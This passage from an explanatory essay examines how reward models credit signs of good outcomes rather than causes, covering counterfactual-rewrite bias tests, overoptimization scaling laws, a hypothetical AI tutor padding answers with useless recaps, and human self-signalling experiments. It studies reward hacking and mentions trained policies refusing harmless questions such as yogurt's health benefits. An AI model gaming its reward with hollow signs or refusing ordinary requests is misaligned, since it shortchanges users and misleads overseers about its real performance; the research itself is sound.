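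A dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the version with the attribute changed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) accept in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that perfect counterfactual text is unattainable, and researchers approximate it with a language model's rewrites. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the attribute and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, even though fixing the typos caused the rise.

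RATE corrects for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o's second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, which is the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rewrite each response to reverse the attribute.
2. Rewrite the result to reverse the attribute again.
3. Take the two rewrites, ignoring the original, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
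4. Average these differences over all the responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds an opening vowel as when it removes one. Second, a side effect must change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for recaps. If the rewriter adds a cheerful farewell whenever it adds a recap, and deletes the farewell along with the recap, the estimate will include the effect of the farewell.

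The researchers tested RATE in cases where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In reviews that start with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. RATE's estimate for the opening vowel stayed near zero, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative. In another test, a sentiment classifier served as the reward model and the attribute was length. Across about 9,000 film reviews, the researchers raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long to match. The naive estimate changed with this artificial correlation, while RATE's again stayed near zero and the single-rewrite estimate moved only slightly. A third test, on 5,148 chatbot responses, gave a similar result for helpfulness, which should have a constant positive effect. The second rewrite therefore matters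 most when the rewriter makes a systematic change that strongly affects the score.

Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. On leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. Some of the apparent bias towards long answers may therefore be a response to other qualities that long answers tend to have. Someone still has to check that the rewrites make sense. For example, GPT-4o gave a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone by asking whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

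### Later attribute tests

Researchers have since tried other ways to handle imperfect rewrites. *BiasReducer* (2026) subtracts a matched control rewrite from the rewrite that changes the attribute, so that changes common to both cancel. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks that the attribute applies to the response and picks out the relevant passage. Two language models then grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it made the intended change and little else. *VoirDire* (2026) bounds how much bad rewrites can distort tests of language models as judges. The bound grows with the ratio of rewriting error to the real effect, so subtle biases are the hardest to measure reliably.

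*DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons. It keeps the rejected response fixed, neutralises surface features of the chosen one, such as formatting or tone, and records how much the gap between their scores changes and whether the preference reverses. A reversal is more serious, because the reward model would then favour the response that raters rejected. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets sensitivity to zero, so a zero can mean that the reward model is robust or that nobody tested it.

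Recent reward models do badly on tests of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The models also preferred the styles of particular language models and answers in a particular position.

These tests require someone to choose the attribute first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate biases, test them and refine the promising ones. It reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. A team that has already trained a policy can also test whatever the policy now does more often than before, as Meta's researchers could have done with their chatbot's goodbyes.

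### Watching the outcome as well

In the tutor example, a perfect attribute test would find that a unit of recapping and a unit of practice each raise the predicted gain by 2. The company can't tell from these scores that only practice helps the pupil, so it also has to measure the outcome when it changes an attribute. This test has four possible results.

| Does the score change? | Does the outcome change? | Diagnosis | Example |
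|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A cause that the reward model credits | Practice |
| Yes | No | A sign | Recaps |
| No | Yes | A cause that the reward model misses | Time to think, if transcripts leave out pauses |
| No | No | An irrelevant feature | The colour of the chat window |

Real attributes may fall between these cases. If recaps raised the exam gain by 0.2 and the predicted gain by 2, they would be a weak cause whose effect the predictor overestimates tenfold. An attribute can also raise the score and lower the outcome, which is worse than being only a sign of a good outcome.

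A team that finds no change in the outcome also has to show that it could have detected one. Suppose pupils' gains have a standard deviation of 10 marks. With 100 pupils in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about 2.8 marks, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with the 2-mark effect predicted from the score. With 400 per group, the margin is about 1.4 marks, so the same result would rule out that effect. The company can't save money by rewriting old transcripts, because those pupils have already had their sessions and sat the exam.

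The closest published study measures approval instead of a later outcome. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. It compared reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs for each attribute. Reward models and people both tended to prefer lists and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

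Measuring people's preference for jargon in existing data can give a different result from varying the jargon deliberately. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. People chose jargon less often when it was the main difference between two responses. Perhaps jargon in ordinary data accompanies expertise that people value. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

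Comparing average preferences isn't enough. The reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, yet the two disagreed on roughly 40% of the individual pairs.

By the four-way test, list formatting is a cause of approval. But nobody checked whether the lists helped readers do anything, so they could still be only a sign of a useful answer.

### Predicted and realized gains

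Comparing the total predicted gain with the total real gain covers every attribute at once, including any the team didn't think to test. In the tutor example, the predicted gain was 20 and the real gain was 4, so the gap was 16, or 80% of the predicted gain.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gap between proxy reward and true reward grows with optimization. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimized policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

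Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score R then followed

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimization. A penalty for drift had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

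The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization in these methods, and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much real improvement a given amount of data can support. If σ is the spread of true rewards, K the allowed divergence and M the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly

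σ√(2 min(K, log(pM))),

where p is the chance that a given response in the data is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization brings no further real gain. The limit rises very slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward.

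Neither study contains a hidden confounder like the tutors' conscientiousness. The gold model and the proxy take the same text as input, so nothing outside the text affects the gold model's labels. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, responses have no features, only independent random rewards. A policy can therefore stop improving even when there are no signs for it to produce.

Noise alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. If a policy selects responses with high scores, half of the predicted gain will come from noise, so the gap will be 50%. The gap can widen further through extrapolation, which Gao and colleagues think explains most of the eventual decline in their gold scores. They expect causal errors to look much like noise in their experiments, so the shape of the curve would not reveal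 them.

The gap is therefore an upper limit on how much of the predicted gain could be due to signs, but it doesn't identify them. The limit can be too low if the reward model also misses a real benefit. Suppose the trained tutor also gives pupils more time to think, which adds 5 to the exam gain and nothing to the prediction. The real gain is then 9 and the gap is 11, although recaps still account for 16 points of false gain.

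A gap between reward and accuracy can arise because responses are cut off before the answer, as happened in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026). Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a language model for citations, legal jargon and length, and tested it on yes-or-no legal questions. During training, the score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a measure of correct answers stayed near zero. On separate test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward for length encouraged the model to use them all, so most responses ended before the required answer line. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, which accounts for the entire fall in accuracy, so that fall is not evidence that the model lost its ability to reason. On the 35 or so questions it did answer, the trained model was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training.

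When the outcome is slow to arrive, a team can get an early warning by scoring the policy's responses with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) did this for policies trained to be harmless, some of which refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model favoured such refusals, and the second one penalised them. Agreement between two reward models is less informative than disagreement, because both may have learned the same sign from similar data.

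### A protocol for the tutor company

The company suspects that its AI tutor has learned to write recaps that don't help. It should first use RATE to measure whether and how much recaps raise the predicted gain. It should also collect new sessions by human tutors and look at those with high predicted gains. Recaps by human tutors are still good evidence of conscientiousness, so if the actual gains in these sessions are much smaller than predicted, noise or overfitting is at least part of the problem.

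The main test is a randomized trial with five groups of pupils. One group gets the starting tutor, from before the company trained it against the predictor, and another gets the trained tutor. The other three get versions in which a separate language model adds or removes recaps before the pupil sees the text. That model should also neutrally rewrite the messages for the first two groups, so that its side effects are as similar as possible in all five. The table shows the gains over the starting tutor that the earlier numerical example would produce under three hypotheses about recaps.

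| Group | Predicted gain | Real gain if recaps are only a sign | Real gain if recaps work as predicted | Real gain if only the first extra unit helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting tutor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting tutor, one extra unit of recapping | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Starting tutor, eight extra units | 16 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Trained tutor, recapping cut to the starting level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
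| Trained tutor | 20 | 4 | 20 | 6 |

Each pupil should stay in the same group for a whole term, so that the trial includes any change in the pupil's habits, such as taking fewer notes. The company should then compare the groups' marks on the end-of-term exam, using examiners who don't know which tutor each pupil had. It should try to get a mark for every pupil it assigned, including those who stopped using the tutor. The group with one extra unit of recapping needs the most pupils, since the company has to distinguish a gain of 2 from a gain of 0.

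Several results would count against the diagnosis. If RATE shows that recaps don't affect the predicted gain, the tutor must be writing them for some other reason. If pupils with the trained tutor score about 16 marks higher than pupils whose tutor had its recaps cut, the recaps work. If one extra unit of recapping helps but the other seven don't, the failure is extremal, and limiting recaps may be enough to fix it. If the trained tutor falls just as far short of its predicted gain without the extra recaps, the error comes from some other behaviour.

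The trial could also miss an indirect benefit. Writing a recap might help the tutor plan better practice, and that benefit would remain after the editing model removed the recap. To test for it, the company would have to train another tutor without any reward for recaps and compare the two tutors' pupils. If the new tutor set worse practice and its pupils did worse in the exam, the recaps were helping indirectly.

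## Experiments on people who act to get good news about themselves

People also produce signs of good outcomes when they can't cause the outcomes themselves. In the early 1990s, researchers reported that balding men had more heart disease, although nobody claimed that baldness caused it. At a colloquium on self-deception covered by the Stanford University News Service, the philosopher Kent Bach suggested that some men who hadn't minded being bald might now start using a hair-loss drug because of the correlation. Regrowing hair would remove the bad sign without making their hearts healthier.

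*Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) describes an action as self-signalling when a person takes it to get good news about their own disposition or prospects, even though the action changes neither. No reward model trains people to act this way, and they can often work out that it won't help, so psychologists have tried to find out whether they do it, and under what conditions.

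### The cold-water study

In the best-known experiment, Quattrone and Tversky (1984, *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it. They then told the students, falsely, that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens life, and that doctors can detect it from how exercise affects tolerance for cold. Half the students heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and the other half heard the opposite. Charts of lifespans for the two types of heart supported the story (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010, *Self-deception as self-signalling*). After a minute on an exercise bike, everyone repeated the cold-water test.

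Most students changed their time in the direction they believed was a sign of good health. Exercise, practice or numbness can't explain this, because they would have affected both groups the same way. The change also couldn't benefit the students, since the condition was supposedly inborn.

The size of the change is less certain. Dinamicas Grupales, a popular website, reports that the average rose from 35 seconds to more than 45 in the group that thought tolerance was healthy, while the other group started at about 45 seconds and then gave up sooner. These figures are secondhand, but if they are right, the groups happened to start about ten seconds apart. A chance gap tends to shrink on a second test, which would move both groups in the predicted direction. But shrinkage alone would bring both towards about 40 seconds, and the first group went past 45.

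Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had deliberately changed their time. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 denied it and 9 admitted it indirectly. Many of the 9 said the water had changed temperature, which it hadn't. About 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it. Tversky concluded that people have to deny the attempt to themselves before they can believe the good news.

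That conclusion relies on a comparison group of only nine people. If the percentages stand for 17 of the 29 deniers and 2 of the 9 others, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The gap also doesn't show that the denials were sincere. A student willing to mislead the researchers about trying might also tell them that the test had gone fine.

Quattrone and Tversky also argued that many of the deniers held two contradictory beliefs, a conscious one that they hadn't tried to change their time and an unconscious one that they had. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) is willing to grant that many students tried and that most denials were sincere, but sees no need for the unconscious belief. Wanting a healthy heart and believing that a longer or shorter time would be evidence of one is enough to explain a student's behaviour. The same wish could then lead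 the student to believe that the change wasn't deliberate, which is easy to believe because most people think they can't control their pain threshold.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that Mele's explanation requires more than an ordinary bias can do. Whatever changed a student's time had to produce the evidence as well as interpret it, so they think it had to register both the natural time and the altered one. But a student could simply treat slightly worse pain as still bearable, without estimating when they would otherwise have stopped. If so, a person can produce a false sign without representing it as false, just as an AI tutor can learn to write recaps without representing them as useless.

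### The voting experiment

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes on the paper, respondents imagined that they supported Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independent voters. Some read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its own supporters would win.

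One vote among millions has the same tiny effect under either theory. But under the turnout theory, supporters can take their own decision to vote as evidence that like-minded people will vote too, and therefore that their party will win. Respondents were more likely to say they would vote after reading that theory, and more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters. Prelec and Bodner call this kind of self-signalling "magical" because it involves feeling that one's own vote makes other people vote.

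The evidence here is weaker than in the cold-water study. One objection, raised in the Wikisum notes, is that people may not do in a real election what they say they would do on a questionnaire. The turnout theory may also have made voting feel like more of a duty, since it implied that the result depended on people like them. And respondents who thought their decision would influence others were wrong about how elections work, but they were choosing what they took to be a cause rather than knowingly choosing a mere sign.

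Someone could also vote because voting is evidence of a good outcome, without confusing evidence with causation. Evidential decision theory recommends this, for much the same reason that it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The experiment can't distinguish respondents who reasoned this way from those who engaged in magical thinking.

### Vague feedback and denied effort

Researchers later studied which conditions make self-signalling possible. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, ran four experiments in which they told participants to do a dot-tracking task as quickly as they could. They told some participants that going fast indicated above-average intelligence, and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. The second group could get good news only by going more slowly than instructed.

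The researchers found self-deception only when participants received vague feedback on their performance instead of precise values. They explain this using the difference between seeing and doing. A person who deliberately slows down has intervened, so the slower time isn't evidence about their intelligence. To get good news from it, they have to treat it as something that merely happened, like a reading on a barometer that nobody has touched. Vague feedback makes this easier, because being told they were "a bit slow" is easier to put down to natural pace than a time three seconds worse than the last one.

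The diagnostic value of the feedback made no difference, which fits less well with the idea that people want news about their intelligence. If they do, they should be more tempted to manipulate feedback that tells them more about it. Perhaps participants paid little attention to how informative the feedback was.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, studied what people believe about their own effort. Of these later studies, their first experiment is the closest to the cold-water study, though it isn't an exact replication. Women took a pain-tolerance test that supposedly indicated the future quality of their skin. They changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their judgements of how much effort they had made shifted in the opposite direction. A second experiment found the same pattern in a hidden-picture task, where search performance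 was supposedly linked to self-control.

Fernbach and colleagues explain this with what they call a mixed belief model. A person can attribute an action to a free choice or to factors outside conscious control, and can hold each explanation to some degree. Suppose a woman thinks that she has an even chance of good skin. If her higher tolerance came about without any effort, it would raise that chance to 80%. If she produced it on purpose, the chance would stay at 50%. Let w be the probability she gives to having done it on purpose. Her chance of good skin is then

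0.5w + 0.8(1 − w).

The result is 50% at w = 1 and 74% at w = 0.2. Even partly convincing herself that she made no effort gives her some good news, and going further gives her more. People can't measure their own effort precisely, so nothing keeps her estimate at the true value.

The same kind of ambiguity can make it easy to take credit for a score. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* describes an experiment in which 71 people took four short trivia tests and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. On the first test, one group had an answer key at the bottom of the page. The instructions allowed them to check their answers as they went but asked them to do their own work. In similar earlier experiments, people who scored well with an answer key overestimated how well they would do on later tests. The cash gave them an ordinary reason to cheat, so the cheating needn't have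 been self-signalling. But they seem to have read their scores as evidence of knowledge without allowing enough for the answer key.

### Guesses that seem to come true

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted a test in which self-deception costs money and happens many times, so that they could measure it in each person. They recruited 85 students at Princeton and excluded anyone at all familiar with Korean writing. In the first phase, the students saw 100 Korean characters and classified each as more "male-like" or more "female-like". The right answer was whatever most members of an earlier group had said. Students earned two cents for each right answer and received no feedback.

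In the second phase, the same characters appeared in a different order. Before each one appeared, the student guessed whether it would be male-like or female-like, and then classified it after seeing it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. There was also a $40 bonus for the top three performers, based on the accuracy of classifications for some students and the accuracy of guesses for others.

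Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks female. Calling it male makes the guess seem right, which is good news about the student's winnings. But the earlier group has already settled the answer, so calling the character male can't make the guess more likely to be right, and the student will probably lose two cents for a wrong classification.

The researchers sorted the trials by whether the second classification matched the guess and the first classification. In the examples below, M stands for male and F for female.

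| Pattern | Example (first classification, guess, second classification) | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | M, M, M | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Self-deceptive | M, F, F | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Inconsistent | M, M, F | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Honest | M, F, M | 27.8% | 24.3% |

People sometimes change their minds about an ambiguous shape for no particular reason, and the inconsistent trials show how often. Self-deceptive trials were more common than inconsistent ones by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus rewarded classifications and by 14.8 points when it rewarded guesses. The table also allows a more direct comparison of how often students reversed their original classification. With the bonus for guesses, they did so 49% of the time when the reversal made the guess look right and 16% when it made the guess look wrong. With the bonus for classifications, the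 figures were 40% and 22%.

A statistical test on each student's answers showed significant self-deception in 53% of those with the classification bonus and 73% of those with the bonus for guesses. The 30 most biased students had been the most accurate at first, with 66.2% of their classifications correct, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second phase. Apart from any lost chance of the classification bonus, this drop cost them only about seven cents.

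Confidence ratings suggest that not everyone believed their own answers. The 20 moderately biased students, who confirmed 63% of their guesses, became more confident after confirming one. The most biased students, who confirmed 76%, did not, but they became somewhat less confident when they contradicted a guess. They also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly, so they were probably not taking a careful second look at the character.

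Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the two groups interpreted their own answers differently. Students who make a face-value inference treat an action as evidence without allowing for their wish to produce that evidence, so a moderately biased student who calls a character male concludes that it probably was male. Students who make a discounting inference allow for the wish. A student whose random guesses have apparently been right three times out of four has reason to be suspicious, and gets little comfort from another success. But admitting a wrong guess would still be clear bad news, so the student may go on confirming guesses just to keep the question open.

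The researchers didn't measure awareness, and some of the most biased students may simply have misunderstood the rules, thinking that a matching classification would make the computer count the guess as correct. That would explain why they confirmed their guesses quickly, did so more often when guesses carried the bonus, and showed no increase in confidence. These students would have been trying to earn money by doing something they wrongly thought would cause the payment. This explanation works less well for the moderately biased students, whose confidence did rise.

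### People who follow the causal structure

Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, found that people mostly don't confuse signs with causes when asked to choose between clearly described options. This is evidence that people don't often confuse the two in general.

Suppose people who drink green tea live longer. That is a reason to start drinking it if the tea protects the heart, but not if they live longer only because wealthy people drink more tea and get better medical care.

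In Hagmayer and Sloman's first two experiments, participants based their choices on a scenario's causal structure rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In two further experiments, participants treated their own choices much as they treated interventions. The results also suggested that they used causal models to predict the results of each option. Participants therefore behaved roughly as causal decision theory recommends.

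Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as an example of faulty causal inference in choice, and also worked on the studies of vagueness and effort denial. The findings are compatible because the situations differ. A person who decides whether to drink tea will almost certainly notice making a choice. Holding an arm in cold water for a few more seconds feels less like a choice, since the body seems to decide when the pain becomes too much. The person choosing tea can also look for an option that works, while the cold-water students could do nothing to get a different heart.

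The evidence suggests that people tend to choose actions that cause good outcomes when the options are distinct and the causal structure is clear. They are more likely to choose actions that only produce signs of good outcomes when they care about something they can't change, the sign is a matter of degree, and they can plausibly deny having produced it. Sloman and colleagues directly varied only one of these conditions, the vagueness of the feedback. The evidence for the others comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so it's hard to tell how much each condition matters.

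### Signals to other people

The cold-water students may have been trying to impress the researchers rather than themselves. The researchers knew how long each student held out, and a student might have wanted to look healthy to them or to do what they seemed to expect. Other evidence for self-signalling has the same weakness. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite studies in which people shifted their charitable pledges, or their answers to personality questionnaires, towards whatever supposedly indicated a good outcome, but generosity and a good personality also impress other people.

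Prelec and Bodner accept that many such signals would be more tempting with an audience, but maintain that some of the pleasure or pain remains when nobody is watching. Testing people in private might not settle the matter, because someone who has spent years looking after their reputation may keep doing so out of habit when alone. The habit makes sense in ordinary life, where looking healthy or generous causes other people to think well of you. On this account, people carry the habit into the laboratory even though nobody there will think better of them for it, and their behaviour can be explained without assuming that they want good news about themselves.

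The experiment with Korean characters is harder to explain by people's concern for their reputation. Agreeing with one's own random guess is no achievement, and the researchers had an answer key that would expose any false successes. Concern for reputation explains the denials in the cold-water study more easily, since few people would like to admit to a researcher that they had tried to rig a medical test.

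The two explanations can both be true. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who believe their own deceptions show fewer signs of strain, a theory discussed by Mele and by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec. If he is right, a student could honestly believe that their heart is healthy, even though people evolved the capacity for such beliefs because it helps them convince others. Evidence that the belief is sincere would therefore not rule out reputation as the underlying reason for it.

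### Giving up a cause for a sign

Outside the laboratory, most actions are partly signs and partly causes. In one of Prelec and Bodner's examples, a person goes jogging in a heat wave. The run improves fitness a little, but it is also evidence of willpower, and that evidence may account for most of the satisfaction. The evidence doesn't have to be proportional to the effect. Someone who steals a dollar from a collection plate learns as much about their honesty as someone who takes the whole plate.

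What a choice reveals about a person also depends on the other options. Picking an apple is evidence of self-control only if the person could have picked something tempting, such as a cookie. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe unpublished work by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch on goods that people see as virtues, such as apples, and as vices, such as cookies. Consumers would pay relatively more for a virtuous good when the options also included vices, and relatively more for a vice when all the options were vices.

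Researchers can separate the two motives by choosing an outcome that the action can't affect, as Quattrone and Tversky did, but then their students never had to choose between a sign and a cause. Some put up with extra pain and others took their arms out early, but neither group gave up anything that would have made them healthier. The recap tutor with a fixed amount of effort does something worse, because it gives up practice that would have helped the pupil.

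The nearest human equivalent may be what psychologists call self-handicapping. As Prelec and Bodner describe it, a person may sleep or prepare too little before an exam. They can then blame a bad mark on the lack of preparation, or take a good mark as evidence that they are very able. Either result protects their belief in their ability, but the lost sleep and missed revision make a good mark less likely.

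## What the human model predicts for trained policies

The students who held an arm in cold water put up with pain for what seemed like good news. Prelec and Bodner wrote this tradeoff as an equation, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec later extended to cover self-deception. Nothing in the equation is specific to human minds, so it can also describe a policy and the reward model that scores it. It predicts that when developers refit the reward model to the policy's own outputs, the reward for a sign should shrink, but the policy may still lose reward by leaving the sign out.

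### Outcome utility and diagnostic utility

Suppose a person has a trait θ that influences behaviour but that introspection can't reveal. Its actual value is θ°. The person chooses the action x that maximizes

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the trait. In the cold-water study, the terms have the following meanings:

- θ is a student's sensitivity to cold after exercise, and x is the number of seconds the student lasts.
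- u(x, θ°), the outcome utility, is the discomfort of x seconds for someone with the student's actual sensitivity.
- v(θ) is the relief or anxiety the student would feel on learning that their sensitivity was θ.
- p(θ | x) is the probability the student gives to each level of sensitivity after lasting x seconds.
- λ is the weight of the news relative to the discomfort.

Apart from a constant, the sum is what Prelec and Bodner call diagnostic utility. If λ is zero, the student stops when the pain outweighs any reason to continue. The actual trait appears only in the outcome utility, because a sensitive student feels the cold whatever they believe about their heart. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that this distinguishes their model from evidential decision theory, whose formula does not include the actual trait.

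### Two ways to interpret one's own behaviour

The equation needs a rule for p(θ | x). A person making a face-value inference assumes that they chose x only for its outcome utility, while a person making a discounting inference assumes that they chose x to maximize all of V, including the value of the good news.

Suppose a student would naturally stop at 40 seconds and believes that a longer time indicates a healthier heart. Lasting t seconds beyond that causes t²/20 units of discomfort. The student feels 1 unit of relief for each extra second of natural tolerance they believe they have. Another second is worth the discomfort until t reaches 10, so the student stops at 50 seconds. If they then believe that 50 seconds is their natural tolerance, they gain 10 units of relief for 5 units of discomfort.

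A student who discounts knows that the wish for good news adds 10 seconds, and concludes that their natural time is 40. They have suffered 5 units of discomfort for no relief. But they can't do better by stopping at 40, because they would subtract 10 seconds from that too and conclude that their natural time was 30. They would then lose 10 units of relief to avoid 5 units of discomfort.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how the same trap can occur in a stock market. In its model, managers raise current earnings by giving up more valuable future earnings. Investors expect this and subtract the right amount, so nobody is fooled. But if a manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract that amount and undervalue the firm.

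According to Prelec and Bodner, face-value inferences make people think too well of themselves. Discounting inferences don't improve people's self-image on average, but they can push people towards perfect behaviour. Once people discount ordinary good behaviour, someone with an unusually good trait has to do more to show it. Prelec and Bodner compare this with compulsive hand-washing, where washing doesn't convince people they are clean, but failing to wash convinces them they are dirty.

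### An answer that persuades nobody

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec work through an extreme case based on their experiment with Korean characters. A student guesses that the next character will be male, then sees one that they are certain, deep down, is female. Let a be the value of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification, including any effect on the student's hopes of a bonus.

| Student's answer | Character is male | Character is female |
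|---|---|---|
| Male | a + c | 0 |
| Female | a | c |

Answering "male" sacrifices c. Suppose λ is so large that students always answer "male" after guessing male. The answer then carries no information, so the student's estimated chance of having guessed correctly stays at 0.5. Answering "female" would be convincing and would reduce that chance to 0. By answering "male", the student protects hopes worth a/2, which count for λa/2 in the total. This exceeds c if

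λ > 2c/a.

Above that threshold, the student gives the favourable answer even though it persuades nobody, including the student.

This threshold is slightly too low. The derivation assumes that a student would be equally confident that they had classified the character correctly after either answer. In the extreme case, though, a student who answered "female" would fully believe it, and so would also believe that the classification was correct. Accounting for the value of that belief changes the condition to λ > 2c/(a − c), where a must be larger than c. If a is 10 cents and c is 2 cents, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The correction hardly matters when a correct guess is worth far more than a correct classification.

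The argument also needs an assumption about what students would conclude from an answer they never give. Bayes' rule doesn't settle this, because the answer has probability zero. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec assume that the student would treat "female" as proof that the guess was wrong. If the student instead dismissed that answer as a slip of the finger, it would do much less harm, and the pressure to answer "male" would weaken.

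### From the interpreter to the reward model

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model a person as two interacting parts, an actor and an interpreter. The actor chooses what to do and wants a good grade from the interpreter, which infers the actor's motive and tries only to grade it accurately. The equations would be the same if the two parts were different people.

A reward model fitted to minimize prediction error can play the part of the interpreter, which gives the following correspondence:

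| Part of the model | Cold-water student | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, θ | Sensitivity to cold | An unrecorded cause of exam gains |
| Action, x | Seconds in the water | The response |
| Outcome utility, u | Discomfort | The penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Value of the trait, v(θ) | Relief or anxiety | The exam gain that the unrecorded cause would bring |
| Inference, p(θ \| x) | What the student concludes | The estimate implicit in the reward model's score |
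| Weight, λ | Strength of the wish for good news | Weight of the reward against the penalty |

A reward model that developers fit once and then freeze takes signs of good outcomes at face value. The company's original reward model scored the AI tutor's recaps as if they came from a human tutor who was not rewarded for writing them.

Suppose the company collects sessions by the trained AI tutor, waits for the exam results and refits the reward model to them. The new model estimates what recaps indicate about exam results when training has pushed the policy to write them. This is a discounting inference made by regression. It requires data on real outcomes rather than raters' approval, but it doesn't require suspicion of anyone's motives.

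### A smaller reward that is still hard to give up

The self-signalling model suggests that refitting the reward model will reduce the reward for producing a sign, but policies may still have to produce it. This is an inference from the self-signalling model, not an experimental finding about reward models.

Suppose the AI tutor has the pupil's file in half its sessions, and the transcripts don't show which half. Pupils pass the exam 80% of the time if the tutor had the file and 40% if it didn't, whether or not it wrote a recap. At first, the tutor writes a recap in 80% of sessions with the file, where it has more to summarize, and in 20% of sessions without it. After training against a frozen reward model, it writes one in every session with the file and in 80% of those without it.

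| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a recap | 50% | 90% |
| Pass rate with a recap | 72% | 62% |
| Pass rate without a recap | 48% | 40% |
| Overall pass rate | 60% | 60% |

A reward model fitted to the early sessions scores a recap 12 percentage points above the average and its absence 12 points below. After refitting, the model scores a recap only 2 points above the average and its absence 20 points below. Omitting a recap instead of writing one therefore still lowers the score by 22 points, compared with 24 before. Prelec and Bodner find a similar pattern in a person who resists temptation. The more certain the person is to resist, the less each success improves their self-image and the more a lapse damages it.

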